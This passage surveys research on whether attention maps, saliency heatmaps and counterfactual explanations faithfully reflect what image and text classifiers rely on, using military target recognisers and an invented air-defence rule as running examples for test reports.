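Here s is the score to be explained, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The program then adds the identity matrix, rescales the rows and multiplies the layers together, much as in rollout. An attention weight that has no effect on the score drops out, and different labels can produce different maps. *GMAR* (2025) also uses gradients, but to weight some heads more heavily than others.

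### From "it attended here" to "this is why"

The argument that attention explains an output assumes that the weights enter the computation and that a larger weight means more influence on the output. These premises are supposed to imply that the map shows the reason for the output.

Attention weights enter the calculation in every transformer, but a model may hardly need the weights it has learned. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) forced text classifiers to weight all positions equally and measured the change in F1 score, which is 1 for a classifier that finds every case of a class without false alarms. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 for separating world news from business news, but from 0.775 to 0.706 for finding diabetes in hospital discharge notes. The learned weights had entered the calculation in both tasks, but the news classifier hardly needed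 them. Wiegreffe and Pinter comment that attention is not an explanation when the model doesn't need it.

In the earlier example, patch A has a weight of 0.8 and patch B has a weight of 0.2. The second premise fails if A's value is worth 0.1 to the score for "tank" and B's is worth 2.0.

| Patch | Attention weight | Worth of its value to the score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
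| B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

A is four times as bright as B on the map, yet B supplies five-sixths of the total score of 0.48. If an engineer removed A, softmax would give B all the weight and the score would rise to 2.0, so A was lowering the score.

One remedy is to account for the size of the values, as Kobayashi and colleagues did in 2020 (recounted in *Order in the Court*, 2021). Another is to multiply each weight by its gradient. The score changes by 0.1 per unit of weight on A and by 2.0 per unit on B, so this gives exactly 0.08 and 0.40. In a deep network, the result is only approximate.

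### The experiments of 2019

The invented patches show that a patch can have a large weight but little influence, but only experiments can show how common that is. Jain and Wallace (2019) ran the best-known experiments in *Attention is not Explanation*, with support from the US Army Research Office. They trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most were recurrent networks, which pass information from word to word along the text before a single attention layer weights the results.

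Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when they left the word out. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For film reviews, τ was 0.37 between attention and the gradient and about 0.30 between attention and the leave-one-out measure. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the values ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. The gradient and leave-one-out measures generally agreed much better with each other than with attention. Jain and Wallace concede that neither measure is a perfect standard. A long tail of unimportant words can also lower τ.

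Jain and Wallace then kept each trained model fixed and altered its attention weights. In one negative film review, the model had put a high weight on the word "waste", which seems a plausible reason for its prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For this review, they found a set that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Such substitutes existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was notes classified as showing diabetes, where the prediction depended on a few indicative words and changing the attention did change the output.

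In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the less demanding question of whether the weights in the last attention layer showed which of that layer's inputs mattered. When they set the highest weight to zero and rescaled the rest, the label changed for roughly 9 to 14 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset. The label usually stayed the same even though these models typically weighed ten sentences or fewer. One reason is repetition, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic.

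Removing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But when Serrano and Smith removed items in order of importance until the label changed, ranking them by gradient usually took fewer removals than ranking them by attention. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

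Both teams found that attention was a better guide when the model did not mix information between words. In Jain and Wallace's simplest models, which processed each word separately, attention's agreement with the gradient on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith found that attention without mixing was about as good a guide as gradients, or better. Transformers mix information between tokens in every layer, so there is reason to expect attention to be less reliable in them too, although neither team tested one.

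### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's weak correlations convincing but disputed their use of altered attention weights. They argued that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing those weights after training breaks the model they were meant to explain. Jain and Wallace had also searched for substitute weights separately for each text, without showing that any single trained model would produce them.

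Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models, which they called adversaries, to copy the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked on all four datasets they tried, but they could not change the attention as much as the earlier experiments had without making the predictions worse. On film reviews, an adversary matched the original's accuracy while its attention diverged from the original's by 0.405, on a scale where 0.69 means completely different.

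They then tested whether the adversaries' weights were as informative as the originals. They built a simple model that processes each word independently of its neighbours, and gave it attention weights from various sources. The table gives the model's F1 scores.

| Task | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Weights from the original model | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
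| Diabetes in discharge notes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia in discharge notes | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights must have captured something about which words matter to the task. The adversary's weights were much worse on three tasks but did equally well on the anaemia notes. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to a few telling words that the adversary could not avoid.

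This answers the charge that attention is arbitrary. However, the reason for one output still cannot be inferred from a map, because a word can matter to the task in general without having decided a particular case. Wiegreffe and Pinter likewise hold that attention offers "an explanation", not "the explanation", and that their own adversarial models should make anyone who wants one faithful account cautious. They consider attention a legitimate source of plausible explanations, but these are not enough for checking a target or investigating a strike.

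The argument over whether attention explains language models' outputs continued for years. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) recounts later work in which the answer depended heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* reports that Bastings and Filippova asked why people worry about making attention faithful when attribution methods already exist for that purpose.

### Bright patches on empty ground

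Even an accurate attention map can mislead, because transformers put a lot of attention on positions with very little content. In language models, these positions are called attention sinks. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head cannot attend to nothing. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) relates the sinks to a similar effect in image models, which Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) described in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*.

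Darcet and colleagues found isolated bright spots in the attention maps of several widely used vision transformers, often on plain background. In DINOv2, an image model from Meta, they traced the spots to about 2 per cent of the tokens, whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as those of the other tokens. These tokens appeared around the middle layers, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours and so added little information about the image.

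To find out what the unusual tokens contained, the researchers trained simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified an ordinary token's position in the image 41.7 per cent of the time, but an unusual token's only 22.8 per cent. On a collection of aircraft photographs, they identified the aircraft from one randomly chosen ordinary token in 17.1 per cent of cases, and from one unusual token in 79.1 per cent. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to recognise dispensable patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

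A bright spot on clear sky may therefore mean that the model is drawing information about the aircraft from a token that originally described sky. The model does attend to that token, but its position on the map does not show where the information came from. This is a particular problem for military imagery because some recognisers do rely on the ground around a vehicle. A bright patch of grass could mean that the model is using the grass as a shortcut or that it has stored other information in that token, and the map alone cannot show which.

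Darcet and colleagues add a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the model discards at the end. A single register removed the visible spots, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's maps. They also found the unusual tokens in small models, although Darcet and colleagues had associated them with large ones. In one version of DINOv2, they found bright spots at tokens whose vectors were of normal length. They leave the ultimate cause open. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* describes a way to imitate registers in a model already in service, without retraining, by editing the activity of the responsible neurons.

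A cleaner map is easier to read but incomplete. The class token can still collect information about the whole image from the registers, but the map doesn't show this information because the registers don't correspond to any part of the image.

### Tests on newer image models and aerial photographs

More recent comparisons rank raw attention and rollout below methods that use gradients or trace relevance. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) found that attention maps generally did better than Grad-CAM on medical images but worse than methods designed for transformers. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) scored four methods by how well their rankings of image patches predicted the effect of removing them. On ordinary photographs, rollout scored 0.27 and the others 0.34 to 0.38. On a second dataset, rollout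 scored 0.15 and the others 0.40 to 0.46.

*AtMan* (2023) provides an early test of rollout on language models that accept images. It adapted the method to a model that generates text and found large false highlights on the last two patches of the image, regardless of what they contained. The likely cause is that each token in such a model can draw only on earlier ones, so attention accumulates at certain positions. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout would need correcting for this.

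Explanations for aerial and satellite images have had less scrutiny. Fernando and colleagues cite a review which found that over 90 per cent of studies of explanation in remote sensing judged the explanations only by example. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) illustrates this kind of judgement. Its vision transformer labelled a satellite image of an industrial site as AI-generated, with 99.88 per cent confidence, and a map from a rollout-based tool highlighted the storage tanks and pipelines. The paper takes this as the explanation for the model's robustness. However, tanks and pipelines are the most conspicuous things at such a site, whether the image is real or fake. If the tool computes ordinary rollout, as its settings suggest, it did not use the "fake" label to draw the map.

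Fernando and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which a small transformer had to mark the forest in 5,108 aerial photographs. In the standard model, attention gathered in a corner of the image and covered only about 3 per cent of the forest. They then added a training penalty that pushed attention onto the trees. Coverage rose to about 75 per cent, while the accuracy of the forest outlines fell only slightly, from 0.874 to 0.858 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

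The new maps look very successful, but they failed a test of faithfulness. Fernando and colleagues replaced the quarter of the patches with the most attention with a plain colour or a blur, and the model's forest score fell by 12.1 per cent. When they replaced a random quarter instead, it fell by 33.0 per cent, so the patches with the most attention mattered less than random ones. The standard model's map also did no better than a random choice. Fernando and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the highlighted patches lie deep inside the forest, where neighbouring patches can make up for their loss.

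The test covers one small model in a single training run, and marking forest is a different task from recognising a vehicle. But it shows that training can make an attention map look right without making it faithful, with little loss of accuracy. A buyer who judges a target recogniser by whether its maps land on the targets would reward suppliers for maps that look right, even if they aren't faithful.

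### Reading the map of a drone image

Suppose a recogniser labels a vehicle in a drone photograph as a missile launcher, and the attention map shows one bright patch on the vehicle and another in an empty field. If the map comes from the last layer, the analyst can conclude that the class token drew heavily on those two positions in that layer, because this is true by construction. A map made with rollout supports a weaker conclusion, because it only estimates where the information came from.

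The bright patch on the vehicle does not show that the model recognised a launcher by its shape. The token at that position may contain information from the surrounding ground, and the patch itself may be too coarse to separate the vehicle from the ground. If the photograph covers 400 metres and the system shrinks it to 14 patches across, each patch is almost 30 metres wide and could include the vehicle, its tracks and part of a road. The map also does not show whether the model responded to a launch tube, a camouflage net or simply a large truck. With rollout, the map would have looked the same if the label had been "fuel tanker".

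The dark areas are no safer to interpret. A patch that receives little attention can still supply most of the score, as B did in the invented example, so an analyst cannot use a dark patch over a nearby building to rule out that the model relied on that building.

The bright patch in the field may be a shortcut, a storage token or a product of how the program drew the map. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that people cannot reliably tell whether a surprising explanation comes from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method. That is a good reason to send the image to an engineer, who can cover the field and run the model again to see whether the label stays the same. The engineer can also check whether the model has registers and whether similar spots appear on empty ground in other images.

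Attention maps are more useful for finding possible faults in the data than for confirming a target. If the same corner or caption is bright in hundreds of images, the data may have a fault, and checking for this takes little effort. On a single image, the analyst should not count the label and a map that fits it as two pieces of evidence, because both come from the same calculation and a mistaken model can produce both.

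## How to test whether a heatmap is true to the model

An engineer can check a recogniser's labels against a record of which vehicle stood in front of the sensor, but nobody can record the model's reasons in the same way. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which parts of the input mattered to the model would not need a heatmap. An analyst's outline of the vehicle is no substitute, because it marks what a person would look at, and the model may have used the grass around it.

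Researchers test heatmaps indirectly. They randomise the model's weights and check whether the heatmap changes, delete the pixels the heatmap ranks highest and check whether the model's score falls, or build a model with a known fault and check whether the heatmap shows it.

### Randomising the weights

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases what it learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised the last layer first and worked back to the first layer, comparing the new heatmap with the original at each stage.

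Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when the network was randomised. Guided Backprop failed, because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. It computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive maps. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also failed. Both failed methods produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

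With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the last layers were random, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several more stages. The bird stays visible because the formula multiplies the slopes by each pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero and a bright one usually gets something, even if the slopes are random. Adebayo and colleagues found the effect strongest in images with an empty background, such as white digits on black. Radar images of vehicles may be prone to it too, because they have bright echoes on darker ground.

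In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks classified more than 95 per cent of the training images correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, but Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit and integrated gradients still showed its shape. An analyst could have mistaken either of those two maps for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned nothing useful.

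Whether a method passes the check can depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed, as it highlighted the right object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. A tester should therefore repeat the check on the recogniser and images being assessed instead of relying on a published list of sound methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to networks that locate objects as well as label them, as many military recognisers do.

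Passing the randomisation test is a minimum requirement. A program that reversed a faithful map, colouring the least important pixels brightest, would also pass, because its output would change with the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomisation greatly altered the maps of a new vision transformer. It presents this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

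### Deleting the pixels that matter most

A deletion test compares a heatmap's ranking of image regions with the model's behaviour. Suppose a recogniser gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for "tank", and the photograph has four regions of equal size. Hiding the grass lowers the score by 0.50, hiding the turret lowers it by 0.20, hiding the hull lowers it by 0.10, and hiding the sky doesn't change it. Map A ranks the grass first, then the turret, hull and sky. Map B, which an analyst would probably prefer, ranks the turret first, then the hull, grass and sky. The tester hides the regions in each map's order and records the score after each one.

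| Regions deleted | Score, map A's order | Score, map B's order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Two | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Four | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Plotting the scores gives a deletion curve, and a smaller area under it means a better map. For map A, the average heights of the four segments are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, so the area is 0.30. Map B's area is 0.475, hardly better than the 0.50 that deleting the regions in random order would give on average. The tester can also start with everything hidden and restore the highest-ranked regions first, in which case a larger area is better. Map A then gets 0.70 and map B 0.525.

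As with the masked radar images, the weakness of this test is that the score may fall partly because the altered image is unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by deleting 90 per cent of the pixels at random from images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The accuracy of a trained network dropped from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information needed to label the photographs was still there.

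Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It deletes the pixels ranked highest by the heatmap from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the ranking. They first tried this on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried information. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking appeared to work, because deleting useless inputs also reduced accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until useful inputs were deleted.

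On real photographs, most of the methods did worse than chance. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of networks retrained on pictures of food and birds with the top 90 per cent of pixels deleted. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from 15 noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance.

| Ranking used for deletion | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
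|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.14 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Gradients had passed the randomisation test, but here removing the pixels they picked out had little effect on the new networks' accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) obtained a similar result on small photographs, where accuracy held until 70 per cent of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or Guided Backprop were removed. Grad-CAM did much better, and according to the paper, its smooth maps may have given it a slight advantage over some of the other successful methods.

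Retraining creates its own problem because the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. If a good heatmap marks exactly the tank, deleting the marked pixels leaves a tank-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise.

More fundamentally, ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the heatmap, which is a serious limitation for a tester looking for shortcuts. Suppose a recogniser relies on grass and a faithful map marks the grass. ROAR deletes the grass and trains a new network, which learns to recognise turrets. Accuracy barely falls, so the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR may miss important features if other features carry the same information, and they delete several fractions of the pixels to look for a sudden drop in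 accuracy. The map would still score poorly in this case, because the turret is a good clue and is deleted late.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a heatmap can get a better ROAR score while carrying less information about the model. Blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the model, because the blurring program does not use the model. Yet in the paper's experiments, blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the average score in 78 of 81 comparisons using ROAD, a variant designed to reduce the clues left by the shape of the deleted area.

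The likely reason is that ROAR gives better scores to heatmaps that delete compact regions. On another set of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 70.99 per cent after deleting half of each image as scattered random pixels, but 28.15 per cent after deleting one random rectangle of the same area. Neither deletion used any knowledge of the model. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to delete whole objects, as Hooker and colleagues observed, so part of their large lead may be due to the shape of the regions they delete.

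### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can come closer to knowing what a correct heatmap should show by deliberately giving a model a fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who has to approve a network for grading X-rays of arthritic knees, without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. A weapons tester who receives a recognition model from a supplier is in much the same position.

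The researchers planted three shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a small text tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each appeared only in the training images of one class, such as hands of children before puberty. To confirm that a network had learned a shortcut, the researchers added it to images the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85 per cent of those images switched to the shortcut's class. They treated a network as sound if this figure was below 10 per cent for every class and shortcut.

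They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. They treat values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays:

| Method | Faulty network, tagged image: match with a map of the tag alone | Sound network, tagged image: match with a map of the tag alone | Untagged image: similarity of faulty and sound networks' maps | Faulty network, blurred image: match with a map of the blur alone |
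|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Every method highlighted the tag in tagged images. Guided Backprop did so best, although it had failed the randomisation test. But the methods also highlighted the tag when the network was sound and did not rely on it. For dog photographs, gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the network was sound (0.76) than when it was faulty (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. The examiner could find out more by removing the tag and checking whether the network's label changes.

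The engineer in the example does not know to look at the tag. She might examine only untagged images, where she needs some sign that the network is faulty. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps provide no such sign. Their result for Guided Backprop supports this, because the two networks' maps were almost highly similar on the paper's scale. But for the other three methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar.

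That difference would be hard to use because an examiner normally has one network and no sound copy to compare it with, and an untagged image's map doesn't point to the absent tag. Even with a second network, she would need to know how much the maps of two sound networks differ before she could treat a difference as a warning. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation method reveals unknown shortcuts, and argues that some methods may be effective.

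The blurred background was a harder case because the maps failed to mark it even on blurred images. Adebayo and colleagues cite similar findings by Zhou and colleagues (2021) for other shortcuts that are difficult to see. The exact figures for blur are less certain than the others, because an appendix table that appears to report the same comparison gives values of 0.49 to 0.92. Whatever the exact figures, a heatmap shows only which parts of an image the network used, so even a perfect map of the background would leave the examiner to work out whether the network was using its sharpness, colour or content. The brightness of the ground in the MSTAR radar images is a shortcut of this kind.

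Two other types of explanation also depended on the examiner already suspecting the flaw. Concept activation measures how sensitive a label is to a concept that the examiner defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes with few false alarms when the researchers tested for them specifically, but the scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal either. The other type ranks the training images by their influence on an output. It brought up tagged training images when the researchers started from a tagged test image, so the examiner has to choose the right image first.

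Programs can suggest concepts by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of cases and did not work for stripes or blur. In a trial with 200 participants, no method led people who had not been told about the shortcuts to conclusively reject faulty networks.

The study tested four attribution methods on image classifiers, but not Grad-CAM, LIME or Shapley values. Within those limits, it suggests that heatmaps are more useful for checking a suspected shortcut than for discovering an unknown one. For such a check, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected shortcut and generating the heatmap for the label associated with it.

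A weapons tester would need to list the shortcuts the model might be using before looking at any heatmaps. The training records are a good place to start, since they may show that all the launcher images came from one site, one camera or one time of day. The tester can also replace the whole background, which catches any shortcut there, even one that isn't on the list. This would not catch a shortcut on the vehicle itself, such as exercise markings painted on one side's tanks.

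### Disagreement between methods and between tests

Explanation methods can give conflicting results for the same model and input, as Dembinsky and colleagues note. Hooker and colleagues' results are indirect evidence of how large the differences can be. SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared start from the same type of noisy gradients, but on the food pictures, deleting the 90 per cent of pixels ranked highest left an accuracy of 83.14 per cent for SmoothGrad and 8.34 per cent for SmoothGrad-Squared, so their rankings must have been very different. These figures are averages over a whole collection, though, and do not show how much two maps of one photograph differ. Jain and Wallace found weak correlations between attention weights and gradients, which is more direct evidence of disagreement, but only for text.

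When different methods produce conflicting heatmaps, a supplier can choose the one that looks best. Agreement between methods does not prove that their heatmaps are true to the model, because related methods can share a fault, as Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM do.

The tests also conflict with each other. Guided Backprop failed the original randomisation test, passed a modified one, did worse than chance in ROAR and was the best at marking a known tag. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures in their review into 41 groups and found no standard procedure or agreement on which to use. Only some of the measures assess faithfulness, while others assess whether explanations are short, quick to compute or easy to accept. A supplier's claim that its heatmaps scored well on a recognised metric means little unless the supplier names the metric.

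In a 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues still recommend using ROAR, but not as the only basis for ranking methods. They advise publishing a measure of each map's smoothness beside its score.

### What a test report on a target recogniser should state

This research offers no agreed standard for such a report, but the failures above indicate what a reviewer needs to know. The report should identify the exact version of the recogniser and the explanation method, along with the method's settings, its baseline and the label it explained. It should also give the results of a randomisation test on that recogniser. The reviewer can disregard maps that hardly change when the recogniser's weights are randomised.

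The test report should include deletion curves for a large set of images chosen in advance, alongside curves for a random ranking and an edge detector. A steep fall is weak evidence without those comparisons. The report should also state what replaced the deleted pixels and present any ROAR result as information about the dataset as well as the heatmap. If the testers tried several explanation methods, the report should include the results from all of them and state how often those results conflicted.

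When testers plant shortcuts in a network, the reviewer needs to know what they planted, whether the people examining the maps knew about it, how often they found it, and how often they raised a false alarm over a sound network. Results from small samples also need a margin of uncertainty. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate one for a network that inspects X-rays of welds. The network recognised all 60 examples of one defect, but its expected accuracy under the paper's statistical model was about 95 per cent. The same calculation would apply to examiners who found a planted shortcut in all 60 trials.

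A usable finding would be "Examiners who did not know about the planted fence found it in 12 of 50 trials, and reported a fence in 9 of 50 trials with a sound network", rather than "The heatmaps focus on the target". These invented figures would show that the maps had barely helped. Even a much better result would apply only to shortcuts like the fence, so the report should not cite clean heatmaps as evidence that the recogniser has no shortcuts.

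## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the output

Researchers test heatmaps by altering an image and seeing how the model's score changes. A counterfactual explanation describes an alteration that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a bank refuses an applicant a loan because her income is £30,000, and tells her it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000.

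A counterfactual explanation has the form that the model returned output p because certain inputs had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those inputs had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. The applicant does not need to understand the model's weights, and the bank does not have to disclose them. Anyone who can query the model can check the claim by entering the changed values, whereas a heatmap does not allow this kind of check.

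Shukla (2025) illustrates counterfactual reasoning with an experiment on people in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*. Researchers sent university staff identical applications for a laboratory manager's job, some under the name John and some under the name Jennifer, and the staff favoured John. The result shows how the staff judged the applications, not how good either applicant was. A counterfactual explanation likewise describes the model rather than the thing being assessed.

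### An aircraft classifier

Suppose an air-defence system labels an aircraft "hostile" when

0.01 × (speed − 400) + 2N − 0.1A

is above zero. Speed is in knots and A is the altitude in thousands of feet. N is 1 if the system hears no transponder, the radio that identifies an aircraft to air traffic control, and 0 if it does. The rule is invented and much simpler than a neural network, so every claim about it can be checked by hand. An aircraft at 450 knots and 12,000 feet with no transponder signal scores 0.5 + 2 − 1.2 = 1.3.

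| Change to the input | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | Hostile |
| Transponder signal heard | −0.7 | Not hostile |
| Speed 310 knots | −0.1 | Not hostile |
| Altitude 26,000 feet | −0.1 | Not hostile |

The label changes at any speed below 320 knots or any altitude above 25,000 feet. All three explanations are true of the model, and none gives the only reason for its output. An operator who saw just the first would probably conclude that the missing transponder signal alone had determined the label, though the same aircraft without a signal would have been labelled differently at 26,000 feet. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals for this reason.

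None of the three explanations shows whether the aircraft is hostile. An airliner descending with an electrical fault and a bomber on its way to attack could have the same speed, altitude and silent transponder, and would then get the same score and explanations. Wachter and colleagues compare a counterfactual to an account of what somebody believes. If a person trusts a man only because he is a Capricorn, it is true that she would not trust him if he were not, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

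The explanations also do not predict what would happen if the aircraft really climbed, because the claim about altitude holds only if the speed stays at 450 knots. If the pilot climbed to 26,000 feet and sped up to 480 knots, the score would be 0.8 + 2 − 2.6 = 0.2, and the label would still be "hostile". Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the inputs as independent of one another. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public, and that people can use counterfactuals without one to check their own data for errors. In the same way, an air-defence crew would have a reason to check its receiver if an explanation showed that the transponder decided the label.

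### Finding the change, and what counts as near

Wachter and colleagues reverse the training procedure by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input. For a model f, an original input x and a wanted output y′, they look for the input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the model's output is far from the wanted output, y′. The second, d, is the distance between the new input and the original. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second, and the program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

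Suppose the program in the aircraft example can change only the altitude and aims for a score of −0.1. If u is the change in tens of thousands of feet, the score is 1.3 − u, so the program minimises λ(1.4 − u)² + u. With λ at 1, the best u is 0.9, which puts the aircraft at 21,000 feet with a score of 0.4, still "hostile". With λ at 10, the best u is 1.35, which puts the aircraft at 25,500 feet with a score of −0.05 and changes the label.

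A neural network's output does not vary this simply, so the search can stop at an input that no small adjustment improves, even when a better one exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random inputs and keep the best result. They suggest offering the other results as alternative explanations.

Somebody also has to choose the distance d, and the units can determine which change counts as nearest. To reach the point where the label changes, the aircraft's speed must fall by 130 knots or its altitude must rise by 13 thousand feet. If the program simply compares the numbers, altitude is the nearer change when it is recorded in thousands of feet, but speed is nearer when altitude is recorded in feet, because the altitude change becomes 13,000. The transponder change counts as 1, so it is nearer than either, unless speed is recorded in thousands of knots,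 which reduces the speed change to 0.13. These choices of unit don't affect how the classifier labels any aircraft.

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the recorded values from their own median. Suppose this deviation is 40 knots for speed and 5,000 feet for altitude on an airliner route. The speed change counts as 3.25 and the altitude change as 2.6, so altitude is nearer. Over a coast with mostly low-flying traffic, where the deviation in altitude is only 2,000 feet, the altitude change counts as 6.5 and speed is nearer. The units no longer matter, but the explanation now depends on which other aircraft are in the records. The formula also fails for the transponder, because the deviation of a yes-or-no input is zero whenever more than half of the records have the same value. A designer would have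 to set by hand how much that change counts.

The way the program combines changes to several inputs also affects which counterfactual it finds. Adding up the squares of the changes tends to spread the change over many inputs. By this measure, with speed counted in hundreds of knots and altitude in tens of thousands of feet, the nearest point on the boundary is 385 knots at 18,500 feet. Adding up the absolute sizes instead tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs, which is easier to explain.

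Wachter and colleagues demonstrated these effects on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance exam score and race. They searched for the nearest input with an average predicted grade. The first column of the table gives the original grade average and exam score, and the other columns give the counterfactual values under three distance measures.

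| Original student | Squared changes in raw units | Squared changes, scaled by variation | Absolute changes, scaled by median deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 and 48.0, white | −1.6 and 45.9 | 3.5 and 33.1 | 3.7 and 32.4 |
| 2.7 and 18.3, white | 8.4 and 20.6 | 2.9 and 34.1 | 2.7 and 34.9 |
| 3.3 and 28.0, black | 5.3 and 28.9, white | 3.4 and 33.4, white | 3.3 and 33.5, white |

Measuring distance in raw units produced impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4, while the last distance measure changed the exam score and left the grade average alone. The network was the same throughout, so a supplier who chooses the distance measure could influence which of several true explanations an operator sees.

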